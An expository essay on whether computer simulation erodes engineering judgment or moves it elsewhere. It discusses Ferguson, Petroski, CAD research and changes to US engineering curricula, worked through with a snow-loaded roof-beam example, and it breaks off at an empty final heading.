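# Whether Simulation Erodes or Relocates Engineering Judgment

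## What is engineering judgment, and which parts of the work did the computer take over?

Engineering judgment is the ability to decide well where calculation does not settle the matter, including whether to believe a calculated result. Engineers often use the term but seldom define it. For *Defining Engineering Judgment*, Clark, Dickerson and Toader (2025) searched the literature for tools to assess judgment in a design course and found many notions of judgment but no single definition that combined them. To work toward one, they asked a panel of 18 professors and practitioners to rate the relevance of fourteen candidate ingredients on a five-point scale over three rounds. In the final ratings, decision making amid competing demands scored highest (4.88), just ahead of applying one's knowledge and experience (4.82). Defining the right problem, which was grouped with telling important details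 from unimportant ones, scored 4.59, and assessing whether an answer is reasonable scored 4.35. Creativity came last, at 3.00. Sixteen of the 18 panelists were academics, so the ratings lean toward what teachers of engineering mean by the word. In a 1991 interview summarized in GeoPrac's *Ralph Peck on Engineering Judgement (Video)*, the geotechnical engineer Ralph Peck similarly said that an engineer needs a "sense of proportion," enough to look at a calculation and see whether it has the right order of magnitude.

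The education researcher Julie Gainsburg observed structural engineers at work and found that they treated judgment as the final authority over a design, including its mathematics, although they could not imagine doing the job without mathematics. In *Developing Skeptical Reverence for Mathematics*, Gainsburg (2012) argues that engineers need both reverence for mathematics and skepticism about it, because too much or too little faith in it would put safety or money at risk.

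Most of that mathematics now runs on computers. Engineers design much of what they build using simulation, which computes how an object will behave by solving an approximate mathematical model of it. Since the 1970s, some historians and engineers have argued that simulation weakens judgment. Others reply that engineers use as much judgment as they ever did, but at different points in the job.

### A roof beam under snow

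*The New Structural Design Paradigm* (Hess, 2006) borrows a scheme from a 1954 textbook by D. W. Ver Planck and B. R. Teare, in which the engineer defines the problem, plans an approach, carries out the calculations, checks the work thoroughly and draws lessons for later jobs. *Learning to Model in Engineering* (Gainsburg, 2013) combines several accounts into a similar six-step cycle, from identifying the real thing to testing the answer against it. Calculation is one step in each scheme.

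Imagine an engineer is designing a 30-foot steel beam to hold up a strip of flat roof 10 feet wide, with one end at the wall of a taller part of the same building. The engineer first decides which question to answer. The beam might break, or it might only sag enough to crack a ceiling or let meltwater collect, and these need separate analyses. In this example, the question is how strong the beam must be to carry the snow.

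The next step is idealization, which means replacing the real object with a simplified one that an engineer can analyze. A real beam has bolt holes, a roof deck fastened along its top and connections that flex slightly. In the analysis it becomes a straight line resting on two points. Engineers with slide rules sketched that line in pencil and engineers today draw it on a screen, but both have to decide what to leave out.

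The next step is to work out the loads. The *Snow Load Safety Guide* (2013) from FEMA, the US emergency management agency, explains that American designers start from code maps of the weight of snow on the ground. The mapped weight has a 2 percent chance of being reached or exceeded in any one year. Designers adjust it for the roof's slope and shape, its exposure to wind and the warmth of the building. Say the result is 20 pounds per square foot, which puts 200 pounds on every foot of this beam. Wind also piles snow against the taller wall. Suppose this drift adds 60 pounds per square foot at the wall, about three feet of wet snow at the heaviest density FEMA gives, and thins to nothing 15 feet out. The code then in use on the US East Coast and in much of the Midwest first included drift loads in 1975, so before that an engineer working to it had to think of the drift unprompted.

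The engineer must also specify how to treat the beam's ends, as hinges if the connections let them turn or as clamps if the connections hold them rigid.

The calculation can start only now. The bending moment matters most for strength. It measures, in foot-pounds, the load's bending effect at each point along the beam. For an even load *w* on a hinged beam of length *L*, the largest moment is *wL*²/8, which here gives 200 × 30² / 8, or 22,500 foot-pounds. Including the drift raises it to about 35,000 and raises the force at the wall end from 3,000 pounds to 6,750. With clamped ends and no drift, the largest moment is 15,000 foot-pounds, and it occurs at the ends instead of the middle. All these figures leave out the weight of the roof itself. The arithmetic is correct in each case, but an engineer who forgot the drift, or assumed clamped ends where the connections actually turn, would get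 the wrong moment for this roof.

An engineer can solve this beam with a slide rule in a minute or two. A whole frame is much harder, because the share of load in each member depends on the stiffness of the others. Engineers used to approximate the answer by hand with methods such as moment distribution, which repeatedly corrects a first guess. Hanson (2006), in *How Engineering Software Has Changed The Way We Work*, recalls that many engineers worked by hand partly to avoid paying for mainframe time. Software now solves the frame in seconds.

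Checking came next, as a separate job. According to Hanson, the designer and the checker were usually different people, and the designer had to understand every number for the work to go forward. An engineer can now generate a design that looks finished before anyone understands it thoroughly. Engineers who take the trouble can still do a hand check, a short approximate calculation made without the simulation to see whether the simulation's result is about right.

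At the end, the engineer decides whether to accept a beam, order a heavier one or change the connections. Computers now do part of this stage too, because structural programs test each member against the limits in the building code. In *Automation of the design process*, Gardner finds that once someone has divided the real problem into parts that can be modeled, software can do the analysis, sizing, drawing, detailing and scheduling, and can pass the results from each step to the next. He thinks computers are badly suited to the opening phase, in which the engineer analyzes and idealizes the real problem. Hess would leave only the calculation to the computer.

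### How the calculation moved to the computer

Finite element analysis is the standard method for computing stresses and deformations. The software divides an object into a mesh of many small, simple pieces, solves the equations approximately on each and combines the results. *Finite Element Analysis*, a brochure from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), likens this to assembling a jigsaw puzzle. A boundary condition is whatever the model assumes at its edges, such as the hinges or clamps at the ends of the roof beam. Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) computes air or liquid flow by solving the flow equations on a mesh. *The importance of understanding computer analyses in civil engineering* (Borthwick, Carpenter and colleagues, 2013) describes models of water quality in an estuary, where the seaward boundary may be long and largely unknown, and where too coarse a mesh removes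 much of the physics.

Every such result is somewhat off, but usually harmlessly. FEMA gives the weight of a foot of fresh snow as anything from 3 to 21 pounds per square foot, so a small percentage error in calculating a snow load hardly matters. A gross error is a mistake large enough to make a design unsafe or useless. Leaving out the snowdrift could be one. A much larger example is Sleipner A, a Norwegian offshore platform lost in 1991. Gardner reports that a poor mesh led to a 45 percent underestimate of the shear force at a critical joint.

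Engineers at Boeing under Jon Turner brought finite element analysis into industrial use in the 1950s, and Ray Clough of the University of California at Berkeley named it in 1960. Edward Wilson, then Clough's graduate student, recalls that the computer available at the time could solve only forty equations and that the engineer still had to prepare part of the problem by hand (Wilson 2013). Wilson wrote the first fully automated program within a year of Clough naming the method, and in 1965 NASA invited proposals for the finite element program NASTRAN. Computing was expensive. Wilson's memoir, *Over Fifty Years of Using Computers* (2015), gives the price of Berkeley's 1963 machine as $1,000,000, when his salary as a new doctor of engineering was $12,000. Small firms bought computer time by the minute from service centers.

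Hess remembers a 1962 job from this period, a set of refinery tanks about 150 feet across on soft ground. The center of each tank would sink about three feet more than its edge, which would stress the steel floor. The engineer who understood plate theory wrote the program to calculate those stresses himself and sent it off to be punched onto cards.

Desktop machines ended that arrangement in the 1980s. By 1983 Wilson, working part time at home, had a personal computer program as capable as the mainframe program he and several students had spent five years developing. By about 1985 the company that took over his software had added design checks and graphics for verifying the input. From then on, a computer able to run such programs cost less than a month of an engineer's pay. The newest step is to hand the surrounding tasks to AI. Prevatt (2026), in *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice,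 and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment*, notes that the profession's discussions often focus on load calculations, connection checks and code compliance.

### The erosion claim and the relocation claim

According to the erosion claim, engineers who design by simulation lose, or never acquire, the judgment needed to catch gross errors. The historian Eugene Ferguson gave a well-known version in Invention & Technology's *How Engineers Lose Touch*, citing the engineer Henry Petroski among others. One reason behind the claim is that engineers used to develop a feel for structures through long hand calculation, and those who skip the calculation don't develop it. Another is that hand work was slow enough for designers to rethink the model they were using. According to the Institution of Structural Engineers' *Technology and digital* page, formal methods of assessing models have become necessary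 now that this pause is gone. Software also gives answers to people who could not have reached them otherwise. Hess describes engineers writing to a professional mailing list to say they have to design some object and ask where they can get the program for it. Someone who holds the erosion claim can accept that simulation improves most designs and still worry about the rare occasion when the output is badly wrong and somebody has to notice.

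The relocation claim is that engineers still exercise judgment, but now in framing the model and interpreting its output. Its defenders can argue that judgment was never mainly in the arithmetic. Gainsburg found in her earlier fieldwork that the hard part for structural engineers was understanding a structure well enough to simplify it, since an unbuilt structure cannot be measured. Computers also remove slips in long manual calculations, a traditional source of mistakes, and let a designer compare many versions of a structure. MacLeod (2007) goes further in *Structural engineering competence in the computer era*, holding that computer-aided work demands more intellectual effort and competence than the older kind, and that it can raise competence if the process is well controlled.

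One can accept much of both the erosion and relocation views, as Gardner does. He argues that computers make an engineer's feel for behavior more important and harder to obtain. Judgment may have moved into building models while fewer engineers have enough of it. The two sides disagree on the narrower question of whether engineers raised on software catch gross errors as well as their predecessors did.

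### Three questions and the evidence for each

The debate is difficult partly because people treat three questions as if they had one answer: where engineers exercise judgment, whether today's engineers have it, and how newcomers acquire it.

Observing engineers at work can show where they exercise judgment. For *Structural Engineering Heuristics in an Engineering Workplace and Academic Environments* (Barner, Brown and Linton, 2020), Matthew Barner spent three months as a part-time intern at a design firm, working on 18 projects, and then enrolled in four undergraduate courses to compare the use of rules of thumb in the two settings. Citing earlier literature, the paper also reports that as software spread, some old rules turned out to be wrong and others became quick checks on software output, which is the kind of change the relocation claim predicts. Failure records can also help if someone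 sorts them by the stage at which the mistake was made. Gardner concludes that most computer-related errors come from deficient models or from users who misunderstand a program's limits, and few from the computation. Such findings show where judgment is needed, but not how many engineers can exercise it.

Researchers could test whether today's engineers have judgment by giving them an analysis with a gross error planted in it and counting who notices, comparing people who trained on hand calculation with people of similar experience who trained on software. The erosion claim would gain support if the hand-trained engineers caught more errors, while relocation would gain support if the software-trained engineers did as well, or did better on modeling errors. Experience is hard to match because the engineers who learned on slide rules are also older. Counts of collapses are weaker evidence,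 since software has encouraged more complicated structures while preventing some of the errors that hand work used to produce. Prevatt adds that a firm's results can look adequate for years while the understanding of its individual engineers declines. Clark and colleagues found no tools for assessing judgment in design work, and *Integrating Engineering Judgment Instruction into a Design Course* (2026) reports that engineering students have generally had neither formal instruction in judgment nor assessment of it, although the US accreditation body names it in two of its seven required outcomes.

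The best evidence on how newcomers acquire judgment would come from following people through their training. Gainsburg's 2013 study approximates this with 20 people at different stages, from first-year students to veterans, most of them connected with one civil engineering program in California. The coursework gave students practice in solving a model and, less often, in interpreting the answer, but almost none in building one. Only one of the ten students had a solid grasp of what a mathematical model is, and he had worked in engineering for nine years. The four veterans said the ability to model comes from years on the job, beginning with small tasks done alongside an experienced colleague. Two of them partly blamed the overuse of computer models in degree programs. Yet the veterans had trouble explaining how they had learned, and one credited his years of writing beams into computer code,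 which new engineers now do less.

The erosion claim would be stronger if veterans developed their feel for engineering through those small calculating tasks and nothing has replaced them. The relocation claim would be stronger if beginners developed the same feel by building and comparing many models on a screen. The tasks are mostly standard design and analysis procedures, close to the work that Prevatt says the profession is preparing to automate.

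## Why do some historians hold that design depends on thinking in pictures?

Eugene Ferguson, the historian behind one well-known version of the erosion claim, began as an engineer. According to the Society for the History of Technology's *Eugene S. Ferguson*, he was teaching mechanical engineering at Iowa State when he wrote a thesis on the early American engineering profession, which drew him into history. His case rests on the argument in *The Mind's Eye* (Ferguson, 1977), an article in *Science*, that designers hold much of their knowledge as images rather than as words or equations, and that they can turn these images over and recombine them in the mind before the object exists.

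### What the designer settles before calculating

Ferguson's main example is the designer of a diesel engine, who has to choose the shape of the combustion chamber, the position of the valves and the length of the piston. Square corners would give the chamber more volume, but rounded ones would make it stronger. Each question has a range of workable answers, which the designer narrows using experience, the space available and a sense of form. Calculation may fix the thickness of a wall or the diameter of a pin, but only after the designer has drawn the engine. The first motorcycle builders were in the same position, since no science determined where the battery and fuel tank should go.

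In the roof beam example, the engineer used judgment to reduce a real beam to a line resting on two points. Ferguson is interested in the earlier decision to put a beam there at all.

Ferguson supports the claim partly with what inventors wrote about themselves. Oliver Evans, who invented the automatic flour mill, described lying in bed and picturing the whole operation. The canal engineer James Brindley would lie in bed with a hard problem for up to three days, then get up ready to build without plans or a model. Some of this knowledge is in the hands as well as the eyes. A colleague of Peter Cooper Hewitt, who invented the mercury-vapor lamp, felt that part of Hewitt's "thinking apparatus" was in his hands. These stories are about people who succeeded, and Ferguson has no matching record of inventors who pictured their machines just as vividly and got them wrong.

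The old machine books are better evidence. Around 1475 the Italian engineer Francesco di Giorgio Martini drew a hand-worked water pump with two cylinders, and Ferguson found the same pump, barely altered, in books of 1607, 1739 and 1943. Engineers were passing designs to one another as pictures, sometimes with no text. Agostino Ramelli opened his machine book of 1588 with eight large pages arguing that all the mechanical arts rest on mathematics, but Ferguson found no mathematics in the design of Ramelli's machines. If he is right, engineers may credit calculation with decisions they made by eye.

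Ferguson therefore argues that people learn to design by drawing, handling and looking. In the 18th century the Swedish engineer Christopher Polhem built a "mechanical alphabet" of models so that designers could learn the elements of machines as a writer learns letters. American engineering schools still displayed panels of moving gears and cams in the 1930s. In his Invention & Technology article, adapted from his 1992 book *Engineering and the Mind's Eye*, Ferguson describes students who walked around machines, listened to them and visited steel mills. He believed the schools had largely dropped this training by the 1980s.

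### The errors he expected

In 1977 Ferguson predicted that engineers who were not trained to think in pictures would make more "silly but costly errors." His example was the Metroliner, a train full of sophisticated control gear that could not run in a snowstorm because a fan sucked snow into the electrical system. Correct calculations about the control gear would not have revealed the problem, because finding it required picturing the fan in bad weather. He also predicted that the profession would split between technicians who still understood real machines but had no authority over the big decisions, and engineers in charge who did not know what they had lost.

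His later account of a General Electric refrigerator fits that prediction closely. In 1986 GE replaced the back-and-forth piston compressors in its refrigerators with a new rotary type that was expected to be much cheaper to build. Air conditioners already used rotary compressors, but they have a stream of air that cools the compressor and the oil sealed inside it. Refrigerators have no such stream, and the designers did not add one. They had little experience with rotary compressors and rejected a consultant's advice to work with a Japanese firm that had plenty.

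GE planned to run the first compressors for the equivalent of a refrigerator's lifetime, but it cut the tests short. None had failed by then, though a technician with thirty years in the testing lab said that they "didn't look right." Heat had discolored them, the bearing surfaces seemed worn and some parts had a black, oily crust. GE discounted the warning because, in Ferguson's telling, it came from a mere technician. The company later replaced more than a million compressors at a cost of about $450 million.

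### Petroski's case against the extra digits

Ferguson took his argument about computers largely from the civil engineer Henry Petroski. *Invention & Technology* summarizes the chapter "From Slide Rule to Computer" in Petroski's *To Engineer Is Human*. A slide rule is accurate to about three significant figures, which Petroski thinks is no handicap because the data going into a calculation are seldom better than approximations. A computer prints six figures or more, which can give engineers "an unwarranted confidence" in the result.

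With the snowdrift included, a program would give the largest bending moment in the roof beam as 34,921.41 foot-pounds. But the weight of the drift was only an assumption, and a drift one tenth heavier would add about 1,300 foot-pounds. Pierce (2015), in *The Case for Three Significant Figures*, recalls senior engineers coaching young ones to write fewer digits.

A slide rule also leaves out the decimal point. For the same beam without the drift, it gives the digits 2, 2 and 5, and the engineer has to make a rough estimate to know that they mean 22,500 and not 2,250. INCOSE's *The Slide Rule*, from a society of systems engineers, counts this step as a second check for errors. An engineer with a computer can still make the estimate, but no longer has to.

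Petroski also worries that an engineer who buys a program cannot easily discover all the assumptions in it. He quotes a Canadian structural engineer who expected a few specialists in analysis, with little experience of design or building sites, to write the programs that the whole profession would use. That engineer wanted schools to produce designers able to "stand up to and reject or modify" what a computer gives them. Ferguson adds that such designers would have to check the program's results by experiment, drawing and separate calculation until satisfied that the programmer had left out nothing important.

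Petroski's argument does not depend on Ferguson's theory of visual thinking. An engineer who rejects a computed moment after comparing it with *wL*²/8 is using arithmetic and a habit of suspicion. Ferguson thinks this suspicion comes from visual knowledge, because an engineer who has seen many structures notices when a result does not fit. He uses this claim to connect his history of drawing to his criticism of computers, but he offers no test of it.

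### Do the failures support him?

Nobody in the compressor story trusted a bad simulation. The only failure in the article that Ferguson links to computer analysis of a design is the 1978 collapse of the Hartford Civic Center roof, an example he takes from Petroski. In 1977 he was criticizing the belief that design is mainly a branch of mathematics, which engineers can hold even if they work with slide rules instead of computers.

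Others have explained the compressor's failure differently. Wise (2024), in *The Old GE, 1886-1986*, a history of the company, reports that a designer found a way to make a key part from a cheaper metal while managers rushed the reliability tests. Priest and Sanchez, in *Test and Evaluation*, a textbook chapter, treat what appears to be the same case as an example of developing a product too fast. Neither explanation depends on a decline in visual thinking. The technician foresaw the trouble, so the company had the knowledge Ferguson values and ignored it. This supports his 1977 point about authority more than his point about lost ability.

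Ferguson's account of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident has a similar weakness. A relief valve opened and then failed to close, letting cooling water escape from the reactor. For more than two hours, a light on the control panel indicated that the valve was shut, but the light only showed whether the solenoid, the electromagnet that opened the valve, was on. Ferguson argues that the designer assumed the valve would always close once the solenoid was off, and that a checker who had dealt with sticky valves might have objected.

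The President's Commission that investigated the accident confirmed that the light showed only that a signal had gone to the valve. But the plant had installed the light after the valve stuck open a year earlier. Valves of this kind had stuck open nine times at plants with reactors from the same manufacturer, which had not told its customers. People in the industry knew well that the valves could stick, but the knowledge did not reach everyone who needed it. Designers with better visual training might have helped, but a letter from the manufacturer warning its customers would have helped too.

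Ferguson kept a file of newspaper stories about failures, and several of his examples come from the first half of 1990. Newspapers rarely report on designs that work, so these cases cannot show whether the new training produces more errors than the old.

Hindsight also affects how writers judge each case. In the *Harvard Business Review* article *Cold Competition*, Magaziner and Patinkin (1989) praised the same GE compressor as proof that investment in technology and people could keep jobs in the United States. They admired the company for mass-producing parts to tolerances that nobody had attempted before. After the recall, Ferguson listed the same tolerances among the signs of bad judgment.

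Some of Ferguson's own examples count against his argument. The Quebec Bridge collapsed in 1907 and killed 74 workers, and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge fell in 1940. Their designers had learned by drawing and had no computers. Ferguson explains that the Quebec engineers applied the rules for ordinary columns to enormous ones, and that the designers of suspension bridges had forgotten similar failures in the 19th century. Both explanations are plausible, and both show that learning by drawing did not protect engineers who had moved beyond their experience.

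Ferguson also mentions a radio telescope in Green Bank, West Virginia, that was built in 1962 and collapsed in 1989. An independent panel found that parts of it had carried stresses far above what designers would now permit, and that computerized analysis would identify such weak points. Ferguson replies only that structures designed with computers will collapse one day as well. That is true, but it doesn't answer the panel, which had found an error that simulation could have prevented.

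### Spatial ability and success in engineering

Psychologists have studied spatial ability, which is narrower than Ferguson's mind's eye but overlaps with it. It is the skill of manipulating shapes in the mind, such as working out what solid a flat pattern will make when folded. Researchers at Vanderbilt University found that exceptional spatial ability at 13 predicted creative and scholarly achievement more than thirty years later, beyond what more traditional measures predicted (*Early spatial reasoning predicts later creativity and innovation, especially in STEM fields*, 2013). Uttal (2013) describes another long study, in which spatial scores in high school predicted who would be working in science, technology, engineering or mathematics 11 years later.

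These results support Ferguson's complaint that schools undervalue a kind of thinking that matters in technical work, but they don't justify ranking it above mathematics. Lubinski and Kell (2018) report that long-term forecasts are more accurate when they combine spatial, mathematical and verbal scores, and that assessing any one of the three alone is a mistake.

Individual studies differ widely on whether teaching can raise spatial ability. Uttal cites one semester-long course whose students gained more than a standard deviation, equivalent to roughly 15 IQ points. He also cites researchers who found that training effects were small or did not carry over to other tasks.

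None of this measures how often engineers make or catch gross errors. Someone with high spatial ability can mentally rotate a compressor and still not know what overheated oil looks like. The GE technician learned that from thirty years of looking at worn parts. Much of what Ferguson calls the mind's eye consists of remembered cases, which people accumulate through experience whatever their score on a spatial test.

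### What drawing on a computer does to ideas

Computer-aided design (CAD) software is the closest replacement for the drawing board. Engineers use it to define an object's shape, which is a separate task from simulating the object. If Ferguson is right that designers think by drawing, changing how they draw should change the ideas they come up with.

Robertson and Radcliffe (2009), in *Impact of CAD tools on creative problem solving in engineering design*, looked for such effects. One of them had worked in a team of six engineers building an experimental rocket engine, part time for 12 months and then full time for 8. Three of the six used an advanced 3D program, and the others used a simpler 2D one for much less of their time. The 3D models greatly improved the team's ability to visualize and explain designs. But the engineers who did not use the advanced program came up with more ideas,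 and the best settings for ideas were small meetings with a lot of sketching. Under time pressure, designers drifted toward shapes that were easy to draw in the software. As the models grew more detailed, the team also resisted changes that would have solved several problems, because those changes meant rebuilding too much of the model. Psychologists call such early commitment to one solution design fixation.

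Because the team had only six people, personality could explain most of this. Robertson and Radcliffe therefore surveyed CAD users and analyzed 212 complete responses. About a quarter said that the requirements of the job determined their designs, whatever tool they used. Just over half said that the power of the software often led them to go beyond the requirements and aim for perfection. Another 19 percent admitted that limits in the software or in their own skill with it affected their designs, mostly in minor ways.

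Robertson and Radcliffe's survey gave little support to the worry about fixation. Only 5 percent of respondents chose the answer that implied keeping an old concept when asked to imagine that they had already modeled it in detail and then thought of a better one. Robertson and Radcliffe still list fixation among the effects that are "quite widespread," which contradicts this figure. The share was 7 percent among people who used CAD constantly and 1 percent among the rest, but constant use may not be the cause, since people who like working that way may seek out such jobs.

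The respondents came largely from online CAD forums, which probably attract enthusiasts. They were also describing themselves, and people who are stuck on an idea may not know it. One respondent did fear that modeling early in the concept stage had "deadened my ability to be a spontaneous thinker." Respondents sketched and talked more when a design was immature, but even then they used CAD most.

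*Observing creative behaviours* (2009) describes the proper role of CAD in creative design as contested, with findings on both sides. Musta'amal, Norman and Hodgson (2009), in *Comparing creative behaviours observed when D and D sketch modelling*, found links between designing with CAD and behaviors that psychologists associate with creativity. Vasantha (2014), in *Influences of design tools*, holds designers responsible for knowing what each tool is good for and choosing accordingly, so choosing a tool also takes judgment.

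Teaching may matter more than the software. The education researcher Ivan Chester considers whether courses built around skill with CAD are teaching students "not to be creative," a question Robertson, Radcliffe and a colleague asked in 2007.

### Are simulations pictures too?

One can accept Ferguson's history and draw the opposite conclusion from it. He celebrates a series of inventions that gave designers more to look at. Perspective drawing removed the confusion about size and position in medieval pictures of machines. The exploded view, which he credits to Leonardo da Vinci, showed how parts fit together. The ordinary graph turned a mathematical relationship into a visual image, and Ferguson describes structural engineers who carry families of curves in their heads. A 3D model that an engineer can turn and cut open and a color map of the stresses in a bracket seem to continue the series.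 On this view, simulation gives engineers pictures of things their predecessors had to imagine, such as how a complicated frame bends under load.

Ferguson's best answer is that a drawing comes from the designer's mind, while a simulation's image comes from the assumptions in the model. Designers may notice something wrong as they draw. A simulated image can also surprise the engineer, and it often shows where a part is weak, but it cannot show anything the model leaves out. It can also look finished when it isn't. Robertson and Radcliffe noticed that a detailed on-screen model gave the rocket team "an illusion of completeness" and discouraged people from suggesting alternatives.

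The Metroliner's fan shows that each side is partly right. An engineer could now compute the airflow through the fan and see it in color from any angle, which would help with most questions about cooling. But the image would show snow entering the electrical system only if someone had thought to include snow in the model.

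## Did engineering schools weaken design intuition before computers arrived?

Ferguson traces much of the loss he describes to a change in what American engineering schools taught. The change accelerated after the Second World War, about thirty years before desktop computers made simulation available to most students. If he is right, a 1985 graduate's poor feel for machines may be due more to the courses than to the software.

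### From the shop to the equation

Until late in the nineteenth century, most American engineers trained through apprenticeship, in a machine shop or on a construction site. Colleges then took over the training but kept much of the practical work. The historian Bruce Seely's *European Contributions to American Engineering Education* (1999) traces the move away from practical work largely to European engineers who arrived after the First World War.

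The most influential was Stephen Timoshenko, a Russian who worked at Westinghouse Electric in the 1920s and taught young engineers there. He found that most of them had never tested the strength of a material. They also hadn't been taught to analyze "statically indeterminate" beams, which can't be solved from the balance of forces alone, such as the roof beam with clamped ends. When he moved to the University of Michigan in 1927, he complained that students knew nothing about the physical properties of building materials, allowable stresses or fatigue in metals. He was campaigning for a different kind of teaching, so he may have exaggerated. Still, his complaint suggests that the old practical schools did not reliably give students a feel for materials.

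The kind of teaching he wanted became known as engineering science. Schools had mostly taught students to design particular things, such as boilers or bridges, according to established practice. Under the new approach, every student would first learn the same theory, including the mechanics of solids and fluids, thermodynamics and electrical theory, and later apply it to particular machines. Reformers had asked for more science before. According to *A Chronology of Reports on Engineering Education*, the Mann Report of 1918 recommended that schools return to fundamentals but keep shop experience and industrial training.

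### Physicists, federal money and the Grinter Report

Few schools fully adopted a science-based curriculum before 1940. During the Second World War, physicists held many of the top positions in the atomic bomb and radar laboratories and took most of the credit. Seely says the engineers who watched this suffered from "physics envy." One of them, Frederick Terman, rebuilt Stanford's curriculum around science and mathematics. Several universities created degrees in engineering science or engineering physics, at first only for their brightest students.

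The Grinter Report of 1955 extended the idea to everyone. A committee of the American Society for Engineering Education wrote it under L. E. Grinter, a dean at the University of Florida. The committee argued that technology was changing too quickly for courses on specific kinds of engineering to stay useful, and that basic science and mathematics would last longer. Accreditors then required a year of mathematics and basic science and another year of engineering science, but only half a year of analysis, design and engineering systems combined. Froyd, Wankat and Smith, in *Five major shifts in 100 years of engineering education*, say that the report codified the change and that the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 kick-started it.

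Federal research money probably changed engineering schools more than any report did. In an essay for the National Academy of Engineering's *Educating the Engineer of 2020* (2005), Seely notes that the federal government came to pay for more than 70 percent of university research. Military agencies wanted work on rockets, nuclear power and computers. Schools that had expected professors to have worked in industry now expected a doctorate, and many of the new professors never worked outside a university. Ferguson makes the same connection in *Invention & Technology*, writing that with research funds apparently unlimited, professors stopped paying attention to practical knowledge of materials and machines, and so their students did too.

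### What the students stopped doing

Ferguson lists drawing, shop practice and plant visits among the losses. A National Academy of Engineering article reports that courses in advanced mathematics and theory replaced practical ones in machining, surveying and drawing. In 1960 Purdue abolished the summer surveying camp that its civil engineers had attended since 1914. By 1977, when the National Park Service wanted drawings of historic machines, Ferguson reported that the only college students able to make them were in architecture schools.

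Schools could have added theory without cutting so much if students had stayed longer. Cornell, Ohio State and Minnesota tried this after the war with five-year degrees. Competing schools replied that their students learned the same material in four years and started earning a year sooner, and all three five-year programs were dropped.

Barker's *Undergraduate Curricula in Chemical Engineering* documents the change by comparing the plans of 93 departments for 1970–71 with two earlier surveys. The table gives some of the average semester hours required.

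| Subject | 1957 | 1961 | 1970–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics (mainly drawing) | 5 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Mechanics | 7 | 6 | 5.2 |
| Mathematics | 13 | 15 | 16.7 |
| Chemistry | 31 | 29 | 23.8 |
| Humanities | 13 | 17 | 18.3 |
| Computing | none listed | none listed | 1.2 |
| All subjects | 137 | 138 | 131.7 |

Drawing lost almost three quarters of its hours, and the share of departments offering it fell from 98 to 47 percent. Computing had barely entered the curriculum by then, so it cannot have pushed drawing out. The table also doesn't show science simply replacing practice. Mathematics gained 3.7 hours, but the humanities gained 5.3, which Barker attributes to accreditation, and chemistry lost more hours than drawing did. Barker worked from catalogs and course outlines, which the earlier surveys did not, and had to guess the content of some courses. Mechanical engineering may have kept its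 drawing courses longer, because mechanical engineers draw machine parts for a living.

It is harder to say what students lost along with the hours, because Ferguson's picture of the old education resembles his own. He graduated in 1937 from the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, where he and his classmates regularly toured the plants of a heavily industrial region. Students in farming states had fewer steel mills to visit, so his experience may not have been typical.

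One reader's letter, printed in Invention & Technology's *Learning To Engineer* (1993), supports Ferguson on the timing. The writer, who studied engineering in the 1960s, recalled classmates with better grades who did not know which way to turn a nut and had "no feel for materials." Computers were not the cause, but the school may not have been either, since these students probably lacked such skills before college. The old shop courses might have taught them. Or the old schools may have attracted more young people who had already learned at home, in which case part of the decline started before college.

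### What engineers gained from theory

Engineering science also gave engineers a way to check a computer's answer. For the same roof beam without the drift, the moment in the middle plus the average of the moments at the two ends must, according to theory, equal *wL*²/8, or 22,500 foot-pounds, however the ends are held. Clamped ends carry 15,000 each, which leaves 7,500 for the middle. If a program reports 15,000 at both ends and 12,000 in the middle, the engineer knows something is wrong, perhaps a load entered twice, without knowing how the program works.

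The moments add up to 22,500 whether the ends are hinged or clamped, so the engineer cannot use this check to decide which to assume. Having seen how steelworkers bolt a beam to a column, and how much the joint gives, helps with that decision. Students could learn the sum in a lecture room but could not easily learn about the joint there, and the postwar schools cut back on teaching elsewhere.

Defenders of the movement also point to its technical results. Seely writes that fields such as rockets, jet propulsion, computers and nuclear power could not have advanced without the new approach. Theodore von Kármán, a Hungarian engineer hired by the California Institute of Technology, trained a generation of aeronautical engineers to analyze airflow mathematically. Finite element analysis grew out of the same mathematical tradition, and nobody could have written those programs without a theory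 of how solids deform. The National Academy of Engineering article says that the emphasis on technical knowledge served the country well during and after the war.

This is a strong argument for training some engineers in advanced theory, but a weaker one for cutting every student's drawing and shop hours to make room. German and British engineers had jet aircraft flying before the war ended, and the American universities began their engineering science degrees as programs for a minority. The defenders could answer that nobody knew in 1955 which students would design rockets, and that a bridge engineer would soon need the theory too. That is reasonable, but they would be conceding that the schools gave up some drawing and shop training to teach more theory.

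### Putting design back

Solomon Cady Hollister at Cornell and Eric Walker at Penn State had both pushed for engineering science as deans, but by the 1960s both were unhappy with a version of it that had drifted away from real design problems and from industry. In *The other re-engineering of engineering education, 1900-1965*, Seely (1999) concludes that schools altered the reformers' original visions as they put them into practice. Practicing engineers complained that graduates could not solve problems and that professors spoke a different language.

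Everyone could agree that students should design more, but few professors were qualified to teach it. Dale Corson, Cornell's dean of engineering, wanted to bring great engineers into the classroom to teach students how to trade off technical and economic factors. But Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *The Big Ferment in Engineering Education* noted that a school would probably have to pay a great engineer's salary.

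The largest correction came through accreditation. In the 1990s the accreditation body, now called ABET, stopped counting course hours and began asking what graduates could do. Its new rules, Engineering Criteria 2000, require that graduates be able to design something that meets a need and that students complete a major design project, usually called a capstone, near the end of the degree. Around the same time, MIT and three Swedish universities started the CDIO program, named for conceiving, designing, implementing and operating. It asks schools to have students design and build something at least twice, first at a basic level and then at an advanced one. Olin College in Massachusetts, which built its curriculum from scratch, planned for students to spend 20 to 60 percent of their time each semester on design projects.

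In *When Students Resist*, Downey and Lucena (2002) found that students tended to resist a traditional senior design course. Their earlier courses had taught them to value the distinction between science and design, and they had come to see design as a trivial extension of solving mathematical problems. The study covered only one course, but it suggests that adding a capstone project at the end of a degree may not undo what the earlier years taught.

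An ABET-supported study at Penn State found that, after the correction, programs put more emphasis on design projects, open-ended problems, case studies and group work, as well as computer simulation. The study was a survey, so it shows how teaching changed but not whether graduates became better at spotting a bad design. Cooperative education, in which students alternate between classes and paid jobs in industry, barely grew. The National Academy of Engineering volume counts 34,089 engineering and engineering technology students in such programs in 1989 and 34,136 in 2004. Issues in Science and Technology's *A Makeover for Engineering Education* judged that the center of gravity of engineering education had moved "virtually not at all" in the 50 years since the shift to engineering science.

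### Teaching or software?

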